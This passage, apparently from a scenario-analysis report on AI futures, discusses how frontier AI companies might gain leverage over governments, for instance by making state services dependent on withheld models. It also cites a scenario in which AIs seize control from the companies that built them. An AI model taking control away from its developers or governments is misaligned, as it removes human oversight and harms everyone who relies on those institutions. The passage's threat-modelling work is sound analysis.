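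A writer cannot include every possible disaster, and any particular one is unlikely in a given year. But the chance of a serious interruption adds up over a long scenario. If it were 3% each year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 26%.

### Companies and their governments

Three-quarters of CFR's respondents expected non-state actors to gain leverage over states by 2035, and almost 70% thought frontier AI laboratories would gain the most. There are already some signs of this. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Mistral joined the leaders of the G7 countries at their June 2026 summit. That autumn the White House produced an AI safety accord that calls for independent evaluators and oversight by company boards but, according to CFR's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (2026), does not compel companies to adopt either.

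Companies make the main decisions in four of the filled cells, but in each they sell or publish their best models. No scenario in the table describes a company that keeps its best AI for itself and uses it to become richer and better informed than the governments around it. Such a company could run a country's tax system, power grid and cyber defences until officials no longer knew how to run them without it. It could then refuse a government order by threatening to stop running them. RAND's AGI Coup begins with a few companies dominating the market, but their AIs take control before the companies can challenge any government.

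Governments still have courts, police and control of the electricity supply. Anthropic disagreed with the June 2026 order but obeyed it. A company would probably have to make itself essential to its home country's defence before it could refuse such an order.

An American AI developer could become stronger than foreign governments much sooner than it could become stronger than its own. If a small country's hospitals and tax office depend on one American model, the developer can do serious damage by withdrawing it, and the country's police have no authority over a company in California.
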